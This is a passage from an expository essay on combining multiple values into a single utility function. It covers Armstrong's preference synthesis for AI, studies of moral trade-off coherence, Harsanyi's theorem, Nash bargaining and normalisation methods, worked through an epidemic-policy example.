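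People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences. The system combines them in the same way, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary one. For example, a vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh love for a particular person. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it in an ordering. Without this rule, "I want a simple moral system" could keep adding to its own weight, because it is itself simple. Armstrong leaves some self-referring cases unsolved, including the common human tendency to reject any values that someone else has worked out for us.

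In *Toy model #6*, Armstrong treats logical reasoning as one way of resolving contradictions, with no special authority, to be used as far as the person's meta-preferences favour it. He notes that people do not always change their views when they cannot find the flaw in an argument, and that we would not want them to. An analyst who has shown the official that her preferences form a cycle might therefore hesitate to press her to revise them immediately.

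For some preferences about identity, Armstrong suggests replacing the sum with a smooth minimum. These preferences concern the kind of person someone is, such as being an honourable friend, and he thinks they are more fragile than preferences about the world. One standard formula is

smoothmin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −(1/a) · ln(e^(−a·x₁) + … + e^(−a·xₙ))

where a larger a brings the result closer to the lowest score. Scores of 1 and 9 have the same sum as scores of 5 and 5. With a = 1, however, the first pair gets about 1.0 and the second about 4.3, so success on one preference cannot make up for near-total failure on the other.

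Later, in *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong wrote that the ideal was to copy how people actually trade off their preferences, without choosing a formula in advance. This requires imagining the person in situations far from their present one. That is in tension with his advice to give less weight to answers about extreme situations, since some exchange rates may appear only there.

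### An example from population ethics

Armstrong illustrates the method with someone who has not thought hard about how to compare populations of different sizes. This person is vaguely drawn to total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total wellbeing, but also has egalitarian preferences. They have collected many examples of good and bad societies from history and fiction. Their one meta-preference is for simple theories.

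The system predicts how the person would respond to some well-known arguments. The mere addition argument begins with a happy population and adds people whose lives are worth living but less good. This seems to make nothing worse, and then evening out wellbeing at a slightly higher average seems to make things better. Repeating these steps leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The person accepts the logic of mere addition but recoils from the conclusion.

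Suppose the weights are 4 for total utilitarianism, 2 for equality, 5 for the examples and 3 for simplicity. The mere addition argument has force only from the total utilitarian point of view, so simplicity supports it only in proportion to total utilitarianism's share of the two theories' weight. That share is two-thirds, which adds 2 to the original 4. The result is

U = 6 · U(total) + 2 · U(equality) + 5 · U(examples)

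Armstrong thinks the examples would fit a view close to prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to benefits for the worse off. The combined function favours worlds that do fairly well on all three counts, and allows a little more inequality for a large gain in wellbeing. It rules out worlds that maximise one of the three by largely sacrificing the others.

The outcome depends heavily on the designer's choices. Armstrong admits that he picked these arguments because they are salient to him and to philosophers in the field. He could also have tested the mere addition argument against the person's combined views, where it would have failed and added no weight. A commenter also objected that, because the normalisation uses the best and worst that a person could achieve, two people with identical values but different abilities could end up with different weights. Armstrong replied that the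 method is meant to measure how much this person's actions can affect the satisfaction of each preference.

He also prefers to keep even weak preferences, because they rarely change a decision and an oversimplified function might lose something important. But a commenter imagined a thousand weak preferences, each meant to score between 0 and 1, with a glitch that lets one reach a million. An agent maximizing their sum would pursue that one above everything else. Armstrong agreed that a soft minimum would be safer here, though he still thought it a mistake to discard preferences.

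### Why insist on a utility function?

Armstrong concedes that human preferences are very far from a utility function. His main reason for constructing one is stability. An AI able to modify itself is more likely to keep a utility function intact than a looser collection of goals. He also expects human preferences to settle into a fixed form before long anyway, and would rather choose a stable form deliberately than let unstable preferences drift until they settle. Utility functions are also easier than other kinds of goals to move between agents and situations.

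These reasons mainly concern machines that may rewrite themselves. They have less force for a health authority, which can meet again and revise its ranking. Even for machines, one otherwise sympathetic commenter doubted that a utility function was the right tool. If designers want a robot to accept correction, for example, they want it to make decisions in a certain way. Restating that as a preference about states of the world takes several translations, each of which can introduce errors. A commenter on *A theory of human values*, a related post, questioned whether one should derive a utility function from someone's basic preferences at all if that person has no meta-preference for doing so.

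Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to starting from preferences at all. They argue that preferences lose the "thick semantic content" of values. For example, calling a way of treating patients dignified both describes it and expresses approval, but a ranking keeps only the approval. Armstrong's partial preferences keep some of the description because they come from the person's own mental models, but the final number does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a utility function ignores the possibility that values are incommensurable, and that neither people nor AI systems are required to maximise expected utility. If they are right, Armstrong's case for a single function has to rest on its practical advantages.

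### Do people trade values coherently?

For Armstrong's method to copy people's trade-offs, those trade-offs need to be reasonably consistent. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested this with 1,745 American adults recruited online in 2016. Participants read about a war that one country is certain to win. Bombing the other side's civilians would end the war sooner and save soldiers' lives. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and sacrificing 4 million civilians would save almost all of those soldiers, or about six soldiers for every four civilians.

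Each participant judged 21 versions with different numbers. They did this once with unwilling civilians and conscripted soldiers, and again with either civilians who supported the war (845 participants) or soldiers who had volunteered (900). Six of the versions offered only the two extremes, and the other 15 also offered compromises. Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise in at least one round.

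The researchers then checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a test from economics of whether a series of choices could come from maximising a single utility function. Suppose someone saves all 6 million soldiers and no civilians when she could have saved 4.5 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. This implies that she also prefers her choice to saving 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, which is worse than the option she rejected. If she picks that worse outcome in another version, where she could have saved 7 million soldiers, her choices conflict, because no utility function that counts every life as a good could produce both.

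| | No violations: all participants | No violations: those who compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups unwilling | 71% | 59% |
| Civilians supported the war | 77% | 64% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 78% | 58% |

A participant could commit up to 152 violations. Random choices produced a median of 61. Simulated participants who responded to the numbers as people did on average, but made each choice independently, had a median of 45. The right-hand column is more informative, because anyone who always picks the same extreme automatically has no violations. Among people who compromised, the median was zero.

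Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a function to the average answers. Its form is close to

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c is civilians spared, s is soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. The square roots give each kind of life diminishing returns, so the function can favour a compromise where a plain weighted sum would choose an extreme. The weight α was 0.61 when both groups were unwilling. For the version with 6 million soldiers, the function is then highest at about 2 million civilians spared and 2.9 million soldiers saved. When the soldiers had volunteered, α rose to 0.80, which moves the best point to about 2.9 million civilians spared. When the civilians had supported the war, α fell to 0.49.

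People who change their answer when the story changes are therefore not always making a framing error. For example, most people think it matters whether someone consented to a risk. The researchers conclude that the mind builds a utility function for each situation and then discards it. An analyst could still represent the answers with one function by scoring consent as another value, but only if she knew that consent mattered.

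The experiment also started an argument about the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which an emotional alarm forbids harming innocent people while slower reasoning favours saving the most lives. Guzmán and colleagues had argued that such an alarm could not be weighed against anything and so left no room for compromise. Greene replied in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny…* (2023), that his theory allows people to compromise and to respond to the numbers at stake. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had missed their central point, which was that nothing in the theory would make a long series of compromises consistent with each other. That seems right about the theory as it stands, and Greene wrote in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that it "needs revision".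 For someone building a utility function, the consistency of the answers matters more than the mechanism that produces them.

This consistency may not extend to the official comparing freedom with lives, whose task is harder. Both values in the war dilemma were counts of lives, and the story stated the exchange rate between them. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* points out that real dilemmas don't offer such clear-cut terms.

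### What forced choices hide

Participants in the war study had to give an answer, as do people in most studies that use comparisons between two options to infer values. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what such answers leave out. They assume that a person judges a decision rule, such as a policy for allocating kidneys, by several priorities, each of which gives a ranking of whole rules. The researcher sees only the person's answers about single cases.

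Some priorities cannot show up in those answers. Suppose a rule must allocate two identical goods between Ann and Ben, and an egalitarian wants each to receive one. When the researcher asks who should get the first good, the egalitarian answer is whoever doesn't get the second. The cases for Ann and Ben cancel out exactly, so the egalitarian priority has no effect on the answer. If the person puts 90% of their weight on equality and 10% on favouring Ann, who is family, the answers will reflect only the favouritism. A learner would then give Ann both goods. By the person's own weights, that rule scores 0.1, while an equal split scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover the missing weight from questions of this kind, however many are asked.

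A preference for proportional shares can even be mistaken for a preference for giving one person everything. Suppose the person wants Ann to get 55% and Ben 45%, and measures a rule's failure by the squared distance from those shares, added over both people. If Ben has the other good, giving this one to Ann reduces the failure by 0.6. If Ann has the other good, giving this one to Ben reduces it by 0.4. Someone who averages over the two possibilities will favour Ann slightly each time. From these answers, a learner that treats the cases separately will conclude that Ann should get everything, although the person wanted nearly equal shares. The epidemic authority would have this problem if it asked about one district at a time while its officials cared about spreading confinement fairly across districts.

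Forced choices also hide indecision. Flanigan and Si distinguish two kinds by adding up the weighted support for each option separately. A person is indifferent when both totals are low, as when a runaway trolley could hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and conflicted when both are high and nearly equal, as when the choice is between their mother and a thousand strangers. Standard methods use only the difference between the totals, so they treat support of 0.50 against 0.45 the same as 0.05 against 0.

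Real people seem to experience this. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

To measure the harm, they simulated people choosing among candidates with five features, using 40 random sets of true weights. When a simulated person was undecided, they still had to answer, and the answer followed one of three rules. The learner treated every answer as an ordinary noisy preference.

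| How the undecided person answers | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important value that settles the choice | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the utility at stake in the choices. Typical decisions lost little utility, but the errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. An analyst who wants only a rough ranking might accept errors of this size, but anyone who publishes the weights as a statement of what the person values, or whose rule will face unusual cases, should not.

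Letting people report indecision also made learning faster. At moderate levels of indecision, a learner that used these reports had an error of 0.014 in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. A learner that relied on forced answers had an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people answered exactly as it assumed. A learner that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

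The comparison of plans A and D shows why these reports are useful. If the official picks A, the analyst learns only that free movement is worth more than 70 lives to her. Suppose instead that she says "I can't decide", which she does whenever the difference in support is less than a quarter of the total. The support is 70 for D and k for A, where k is the number of lives that free movement is worth to her. Her answer then means that k is between 42 and about 117, which gives the analyst an upper limit as well as a lower one.

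The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise, and the learner chose its questions to be as informative as possible. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "I can't decide" to save effort, and that the learner might gain less from such answers if its questions were chosen at random. When indecision was most widespread, the learner using forced answers did better, but only on the implausible assumption that people could still answer in a well-behaved way. For priorities that concern a whole rule, Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state the priority directly and then using it to interpret their other answers. The epidemic authority could ask its officials how confinement should be spread across districts before asking about any single district.

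## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

A weighted sum is the usual way to combine scores. It treats an extra unit on one value as worth the same amount whatever the other scores are. An analyst can test whether that assumption fits a particular person and, if it doesn't, use one of several other rules.

### When a weighted sum is right

The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described conditions under which a person's utility function takes this form. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* sets out their main test, which compares two coin tosses. In the epidemic case, the first toss leads either to free movement with 100 lives saved or to confinement with nobody saved. The second leads either to free movement with nobody saved or to confinement with 100 lives saved. Both give a 50% chance of free movement and a 50% chance of saving 100 people, so they differ only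 in whether the good results occur together.

A weighted sum gives both tosses the same expected total, so it is right for the official only if she is indifferent between them and between every other pair of tosses built in this way. Her values are then additively independent. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* proves the converse, that if her values are additively independent, her utility function can be written as a sum of separate functions, one for each value. If she prefers the second toss because it guarantees that something goes well, no weighted sum can represent her preferences.

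A less demanding condition is utility independence, which requires that her preferences among gambles on one value do not depend on the level of the others. If each of two values is utility independent of the other, and scores run from 0 to 1, the function must have the form

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here k₁ is the utility of having the best score on the first value and the worst on the second, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. If they add up to 1, the last term is zero, which leaves a weighted sum. Each value matters more when the other is low if they add up to more than 1, and when the other is high if they add up to less.

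Panchal gives an example from Keeney and Raiffa's work on fire services, where the scores were the arrival times of the first and second ladder trucks. To test for utility independence, the analyst asks what certain arrival time for the first ladder would be as good as an even chance of 1 minute or 5, supposing that the second ladder takes 6 minutes. The analyst then repeats the question with the second ladder taking 8 minutes, and the answer should not change. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 for the slowest arrival to 1 for an immediate one, the resulting function was

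U = 0.81u₁ + 0.34u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂

The second ladder's timing can change the total by only 0.19 when the first ladder arrives at once, but by 0.34 when the first is as late as possible. A weighted sum would have to use the same figure in both situations, so it would be wrong in at least one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum in another way. His theorem is about people, but the same argument works for values. Suppose that each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the Pareto condition holds for gambles. Then the overall utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities.

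Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Let Ann's and Bob's utilities each range from 0 to 1, and let W(a, b) be the overall utility when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, with W(0, 0) = 0. The proof assumes that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Bob.

1. Compare a coin toss between (a, b) and (0, 0) with a coin toss between (a, 0) and (0, b). Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. By the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good, so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
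2. If Bob stays at 0, only Ann's ranking matters. For her, a for certain is as good as a gamble that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Therefore W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0).
3. By the same reasoning, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).
4. Putting these together, W(a, b) = W(1, 0) × a + W(0, 1) × b.

The first step is Keeney and Raiffa's coin-toss test again, so an official who prefers the toss that guarantees a partial success rejects the Pareto condition for gambles between her values. The theorem therefore does not apply to her.

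The weights in the last line are W(1, 0) and W(0, 1). W(1, 0) is how good it is overall for Ann to have her best result while Bob has his worst, and the theorem takes that value as given. Any positive weights satisfy the theorem's premises, including weights so unequal that Bob's score almost never affects a choice. The theorem therefore supports adding the scores, but it doesn't prevent one person's score from dominating the other's.

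The theorem also leaves open what the utilities measure, and the economist Amartya Sen objected to it on this basis. If a person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, two people with 5 units of wellbeing each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2, so the sum favours the equal outcome. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to an AI system's utility function, argues that designers should not add a separate term for equality, because the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition in favour of one. Even if that is right, Sen's point shows that the way the scores are defined can still give priority to the worse off.

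All parts of an organisation need to use the same weights, whatever those weights are. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) proves this for agents whose contributions add up and who face smooth trade-offs. Suppose one district gives up a unit of freedom to save 40 lives, while another refuses to give up one more unit to save 90. If the first relaxes its rules slightly and the second tightens its own by the same amount, total freedom stays the same and more people survive.

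### Multiplying the scores

With three or more values, the alternative to a sum is a product. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states the conditions: one value is utility independent of all the rest, and the trade-off between it and any other value does not depend on the remaining ones. The utility function is then either a weighted sum or

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ)

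The constant k makes U equal 1 when every score is 1. The sum applies if k₁ to kₙ add up to 1, and the product applies if they don't. Both need a utility function for each value and the n constants.

Health economists use the product to score states of health. In the Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a state has a level on each of eight attributes, such as vision, emotion and pain. Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, interviewed 1,043 people in five Japanese cities to find the constants. On a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health, their result was

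U = 1.003 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.003

where each b is 1 for no impairment and falls to between 0.37 and 0.54 at the worst level. This is almost a pure product. Its scores for 53 health states agreed fairly well with the direct ratings of a separate group, with a coefficient of 0.742, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In a pure product, a score of zero on one value cancels everything else. The index avoids this because no multiplier falls below 0.37. Relieving the worst level of pain raises an otherwise healthy person's score by 0.53, but raises the score of someone with the worst level of vision by only 0.22. A bad score on one attribute therefore makes the others matter less, the opposite of what happened in the fire example. An analyst who chooses a product to protect people who are already badly off should check which of these effects the formula has.

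A formula that multiplies scores also needs limits on them. In the two-value formula, raising u₁ by one unit adds k₁ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₂ to the total. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3 and u₂ is −1, this is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so an improvement on the first value lowers the total. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves that when utility has no upper or lower bound, only the additive form avoids such reversals.

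### From the sum to the minimum

A single formula, the power mean, includes the sum, another kind of product and the minimum. For positive scores, and weights that add up to 1, it is

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is a weighted average, which ranks options as a weighted sum does. As p approaches 0, it approaches the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. As p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Values of p above 1 favor options with extreme scores, and as p rises without limit, it approaches the highest score.

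The table compares scores of 0.9 and 0.1 with scores of 0.4 and 0.4, at equal weights. The last column shows how many times more a small improvement in the score of 0.1 is worth than the same improvement in the score of 0.9. In general, the effect of a small change in uᵢ is proportional to wᵢuᵢᵖ⁻¹.

| p | Rule | Scores 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores 0.4 and 0.4 | Pull of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
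| 1 | Weighted average | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Approaching 0 | Product | 0.30 | 0.40 | 9 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.40 | 81 |
| Falling without limit | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.40 | Unlimited |

With a sum, one value can dominate because its scores vary more than the others or have no upper limit. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) considers a fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing. A rate that seems sensible for the present population might make average wellbeing irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger population. Lowering p prevents this but can let the lowest-scoring value dominate instead. Under the minimum, if every plan scores lower on freedom than on lives, the ranking depends only on freedom, even if one plan saves a thousand more people than another.

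The power mean also shows which rules depend on units. Multiplying one value's scores by a factor a multiplies its term in the formula by aᵖ. With a sum (p = 1), doubling the scores therefore doubles that value's weight. As p approaches 0, aᵖ approaches 1 and the unit stops mattering. With a minimum, changing the unit can change which score is lowest.

In the soft minimum that Armstrong suggested for preferences about identity, each score's share of the influence is proportional to e^(−a × score). With a = 1 and scores of 1 and 9, the lower score has 99.97% of the influence. Dividing both scores by ten reduces its share to 69%, although nothing about the options has changed. So Eckersley is right that rules of this kind still contain a version of the exchange-rate problem. Someone must decide what counts as an equally low score on two different values before a soft minimum can limit the neglect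 of either.

### Thresholds and hard constraints

Some losses seem unacceptable whatever the gains elsewhere. An analyst can rule these out by setting a minimum score for each value, rejecting any option that falls below a minimum, and applying a combining rule to the rest. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Wolfert, 2026) makes such minimums part of the method and lets each person affected set their own. A benefit of €1 million to one person and a cost of €1 million to another add up to zero, but the sum does not show that the second person accepts the result.

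Wolfert also objects to treating the weights as technical inputs. A price of €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide does not follow from the physical properties of the gas, and an optimiser that uses it applies a trade-off that someone else chose. This is a strong argument for stating where the weights came from, but not against using a single number. Wolfert accepts a numerical criterion that represents people's measured preferences.

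A threshold rules out every plan that falls below it and gives no extra credit to plans that exceed it. If the authority requires at least 30 lives saved, A qualifies, but if it requires 31, only D and E do, so a difference of one life in the threshold decides between free movement and confinement. If the authority requires both free movement and 50 lives saved, no plan qualifies. It would then have to relax one of the thresholds, which means making the trade-off that the thresholds were supposed to avoid.

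Almost any policy has some chance of falling below a minimum, so a constraint that forbids any such chance would rule out nearly everything. Using the constraint to rank options instead of excluding them would give the minimum strict priority over other values. The authority could instead cap the probability of failure at, say, 1%, or apply a steep but finite penalty for each unit of shortfall. The penalty is easier to combine with other scores, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

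### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose a partial lockdown leaves people half as free as plan A does and saves 62 lives. It saves more than twice as many lives as A and leaves people freer than D does. A reasonable official might therefore prefer it to both, but no weighted sum of these scores can rank it first.

We can plot each plan as a point, with freedom on the horizontal axis and lives on the vertical. For any weight k on freedom, the points with the same total, k × freedom + lives, form a straight line. Moving this line up and to the right raises the total, so the last plan it touches has the highest total. The frontier is the set of plans that no other plan beats on one value without losing on the other. The last plan the line touches is always where the frontier bulges outwards or is straight.

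The straight line from A (1, 30) to D (0, 100) passes through 65 lives at half freedom. The partial lockdown saves 62, so it lies just below the line, in a dent in the frontier. It beats D only if k/2 + 62 exceeds 100, so k must be above 76. It beats A only if k/2 + 62 exceeds k + 30, so k must be below 64. No weight meets both conditions. The average of A's and D's totals is k/2 + 65, which is higher than the lockdown's total at every k, and at least one of A and D must score as high as their average. The same reasoning works for any dent.

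A rule with curved lines of equal value can select an option in the dent. If the authority multiplies freedom by lives, the partial lockdown gets 31, A gets 30 and D gets 0. Whether this justifies abandoning the sum depends on whether the authority is willing to use lotteries and whether the score of 0.5 is right. With lotteries, a coin toss between A and D gives the same expected freedom as the lockdown and three more expected lives, so the lockdown is no longer on the frontier. If half freedom is worth 0.7 of full freedom to the official, the lockdown moves out of the dent, and a sum selects it for any k between about 54 and 107. The square roots in Guzmán and colleagues' function had a similar effect in the war experiment. An analyst should therefore check the scores before changing the combining rule.

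Even when the frontier has no dent, a small change in the weights can greatly change which option maximises the sum. The frontier for lotteries between A and D is straight, and a weight of 69 lives selects D outright while a weight of 71 selects A. Treutlein notes that maximising a sum picks the point where the slope of the frontier matches the weights. A straight stretch has the same slope everywhere, so the choice jumps from one end to the other.

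### The Nash product

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining in 1950 that avoids this jump and needs no common unit. Each party has a baseline dᵢ, which is what it gets without an agreement. Among the options that leave nobody below the baseline, the rule chooses the one with the highest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Treutlein reviews several sets of requirements that lead to this rule. One set requires the choice to leave no way for one party to gain without another losing, to be independent of the zero and unit of each party's utility, to treat the parties alike, and to stay the same if unchosen options are removed. The derivation is short when there are two parties and lotteries are allowed.

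1. Find the point with the highest product of gains. Rescale both utilities so that the baseline is (0, 0) and this point is (1, 1), which the requirement about units permits.
2. No available point can now have coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not have the highest product.
3. Consider the larger set of all points with non-negative coordinates that add up to 2 or less. This set is the same for both parties, so treating them alike and leaving no gain unclaimed selects (1, 1).
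4. The original options above the baseline are part of that larger set and include (1, 1). Removing the others must not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the choice among the original options.

Changing the unit of one score multiplies every option's product by the same number. Scoring free movement at 1,000 instead of 1 therefore does not change the ranking, although it reversed the ranking of A and D when the authority added raw scores.

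The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so maximising the product is the same as maximising

log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ)

A small increase in uᵢ raises this sum at the rate 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ), which acts as the value's weight. This weight is high when the value has gained little over its baseline, and falls as the value gains more. Some methods for adapting weights during machine training use a similar principle.

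Take confinement and no lives saved as the baseline, (0, 0). The products are 30 for A, 20 for B and 0 for every other plan, so A comes first. Now allow a lottery that selects A with probability p and D otherwise. Expected freedom is p and expected lives are 100 − 70p, so the product is

p × (100 − 70p) = 100p − 70p²

This is highest when 100 − 140p = 0, or p = 5/7. The best mix is therefore 5/7 of A and 2/7 of D, with expected freedom of about 0.71, 50 expected lives and a product of 35.7. There, the weight on freedom is 1/0.714, or 1.4, and the weight on lives is 1/50, or 0.02. Their ratio is 70, which is the rate at which lives trade for freedom along the frontier.

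The unit no longer matters, but the baseline does.

| Baseline (freedom, lives) | Best single plan | Chance of A in the best mix | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 71% | 50 |
| (0, 20) | A | 57% | 60 |
| (0, 30) | A, D and E tie at zero | 50% | 65 |
| (−1, 0) | D | 21% | 85 |

Raising the baseline for lives makes the gain in lives smaller, which gives lives more weight. The last row sets the baseline for freedom at something worse than confinement, such as imprisonment. Even D then counts as a gain in freedom, and it beats A by 100 to 60. The authority could change the result by choosing the baseline, much as it could change a raw sum by choosing a unit.

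In a negotiation, the baseline is what happens if the talks fail. Treutlein treats the choice of baseline as an open problem even there, since parties might choose threats to improve their bargaining position. A person weighing their own values has no talks that could fail, and so lacks this baseline. Morton's advice to measure from "do nothing" does not help here, because doing nothing is plan C, with full freedom and no lives saved. No plan offers more freedom than C, so every plan either scores zero or is ruled out for offering less freedom than the baseline. The rule works only if some option improves on the baseline for every value.

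The requirement to treat the parties alike may also be wrong for values, since freedom and lives may not deserve equal treatment. Without this requirement, each gain can have its own exponent, and the analyst again has to choose weights. Some philosophers apply this kind of bargaining to rival moral theories, which raises the same questions about baselines and weights.

### Lotteries and the independence condition

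The Nash rule ranks the mix of A and D, at 35.7, above both A, at 30, and D, at 0. A person who maximises expected utility would never do this, because the independence condition implies that if A is better than D, replacing a 2/7 chance of A with a 2/7 chance of D makes things worse. The Nash rule uses expected scores, so it satisfies the Pareto condition for gambles above the baseline. By Harsanyi's theorem, any rule that satisfies this condition but is not a weighted sum must violate one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

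If the draw selects D, the product of the actual gains is 0, while A−, the plan like A that saves 29 lives, would score 29. The authority would then give up a life to switch from D to A−. If it foresees this, it can see that choosing the draw means choosing a 5/7 chance of A and a 2/7 chance of A−, which is worse than choosing A from the start. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents an argument of this type for all the standard conditions. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the conditions other than independence relatively uncontroversial. Completeness seems more controversial than that, but the paper is right that independence is much of the reason utility is a simple average over chances.

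The reply is that a lottery can be fair even when none of its possible results is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Peter Diamond's 1967 paper among the works that reject independence. If a doctor with one dose of a drug owed Bob a fair chance of getting it, and he won her coin toss, she has a reason to abide by the result, because giving the dose to Alice instead would cheat him. This reply is good when the scores belong to people, but weaker when they belong to values such as freedom and lives, since nobody owes a value a fair chance. The people who would die under A might reasonably want a lottery, but the analyst could score its fairness as an additional value.

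An authority can also keep independence by multiplying the scores within each possible result and then averaging the products. A then beats every lottery between A and D, and the authority has no reason to redraw. But this version violates the Pareto condition for gambles. It gives the coin toss between A and D an average of 15 and the partial lockdown 31, although the toss has the same expected freedom and more expected lives. This ranking may be right for a single epidemic, because the authority will have to live with one result, not an average. If the authority makes hundreds of small, independent decisions, the totals will be close to their expected values, so it makes more sense to multiply the totals.

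## Putting the scores on a common scale

If the authority sets its weights by deciding how many lives free movement is worth, the scale by which it divides each value's scores makes no difference, because it can adjust the weights to compensate. The scale matters when the weights are set without comparing units of the different scores. For example, a person may want two values to count equally, a committee may give each member one vote, and someone unsure which moral theory is right may weight each theory by her degree of belief in it. In these cases, the scale determines how much a unit of one score counts relative to a unit of another.

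### Six statistical methods

Statistical normalisation derives a common scale from the scores themselves. The analyst chooses a measure of how widely a value's scores spread, then rescales the scores so that every value has the same spread by that measure. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare six such measures in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. In the formulas below, u(x) is the score of option x, n is the number of options, m is the mean score and M is the median, which has as many options above it as below.

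| Method | Scale s |
|---|---|
| Range | max u − min u |
| Max-mean | max u − m |
| Mean-min | m − min u |
| Variance | √[(1/n) Σ (u(x) − m)²], the standard deviation |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | (1/n) Σ \|u(x) − M\| |
| Mean absolute difference | (1/n²) Σ \|u(x) − u(y)\|, over all pairs x, y |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so making one equal makes the other equal too. If the analyst also subtracts the mean, the results are the z-scores that statisticians use to compare quantities in different units. If every option has the same score on a value, that value has a scale of zero under all six methods. It cannot affect the choice, so the analyst can leave its scores unscaled.

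The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which economists call the zero-one rule, for moral theories. Max-mean and mean-min first appeared in objections to it. Amartya Sen pointed out that setting the worst score to 0 and the sum of all the scores to 1 would be just as symmetrical, which amounts to mean-min when every value ranks the same number of options. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the best and worst scores rather than the best and average scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added the other three methods.

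### What each method does to the six plans

The next table applies the methods to the epidemic plans, with equal weights and a baseline of zero. Dividing the scale for lives by the scale for freedom gives the number of lives that each method treats as equal to free movement. As before, A beats D only when that number is above 70.

| Method | Scale, freedom | Scale, lives | Free movement in lives | Total, A | Total, D |
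|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 65 | 130 | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 35 | 70 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 31.5 | 63 | 2.95 | 3.18 |
| Deviation from the median | 0.5 | 21.7 | 43 | 3.38 | 4.62 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 31.7 | 63 | 2.95 | 3.16 |

The methods disagree because the plans' scores are spread differently on the two values. On freedom, three plans have the top score and three the bottom, so every plan is as far from the average as the range allows. On lives saved, D scores 100 and the other five plans score between 0 and 40, so dividing by the range of 100 leaves those five between 0 and 0.4. After range normalisation, the standard deviation is 0.5 for freedom but only about 0.31 for lives, so plans typically differ more on freedom. Range normalisation always favours a value that sorts options into two classes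 like this. Variance normalisation corrects for it, which lowers the worth of free movement from 100 lives to 63 and puts D first.

If A and D were the only plans, every method would make free movement worth exactly 70 lives, and the two plans would tie. The four plans that cannot come first therefore break the tie, which is odd if the exchange rate is supposed to express how much freedom matters.

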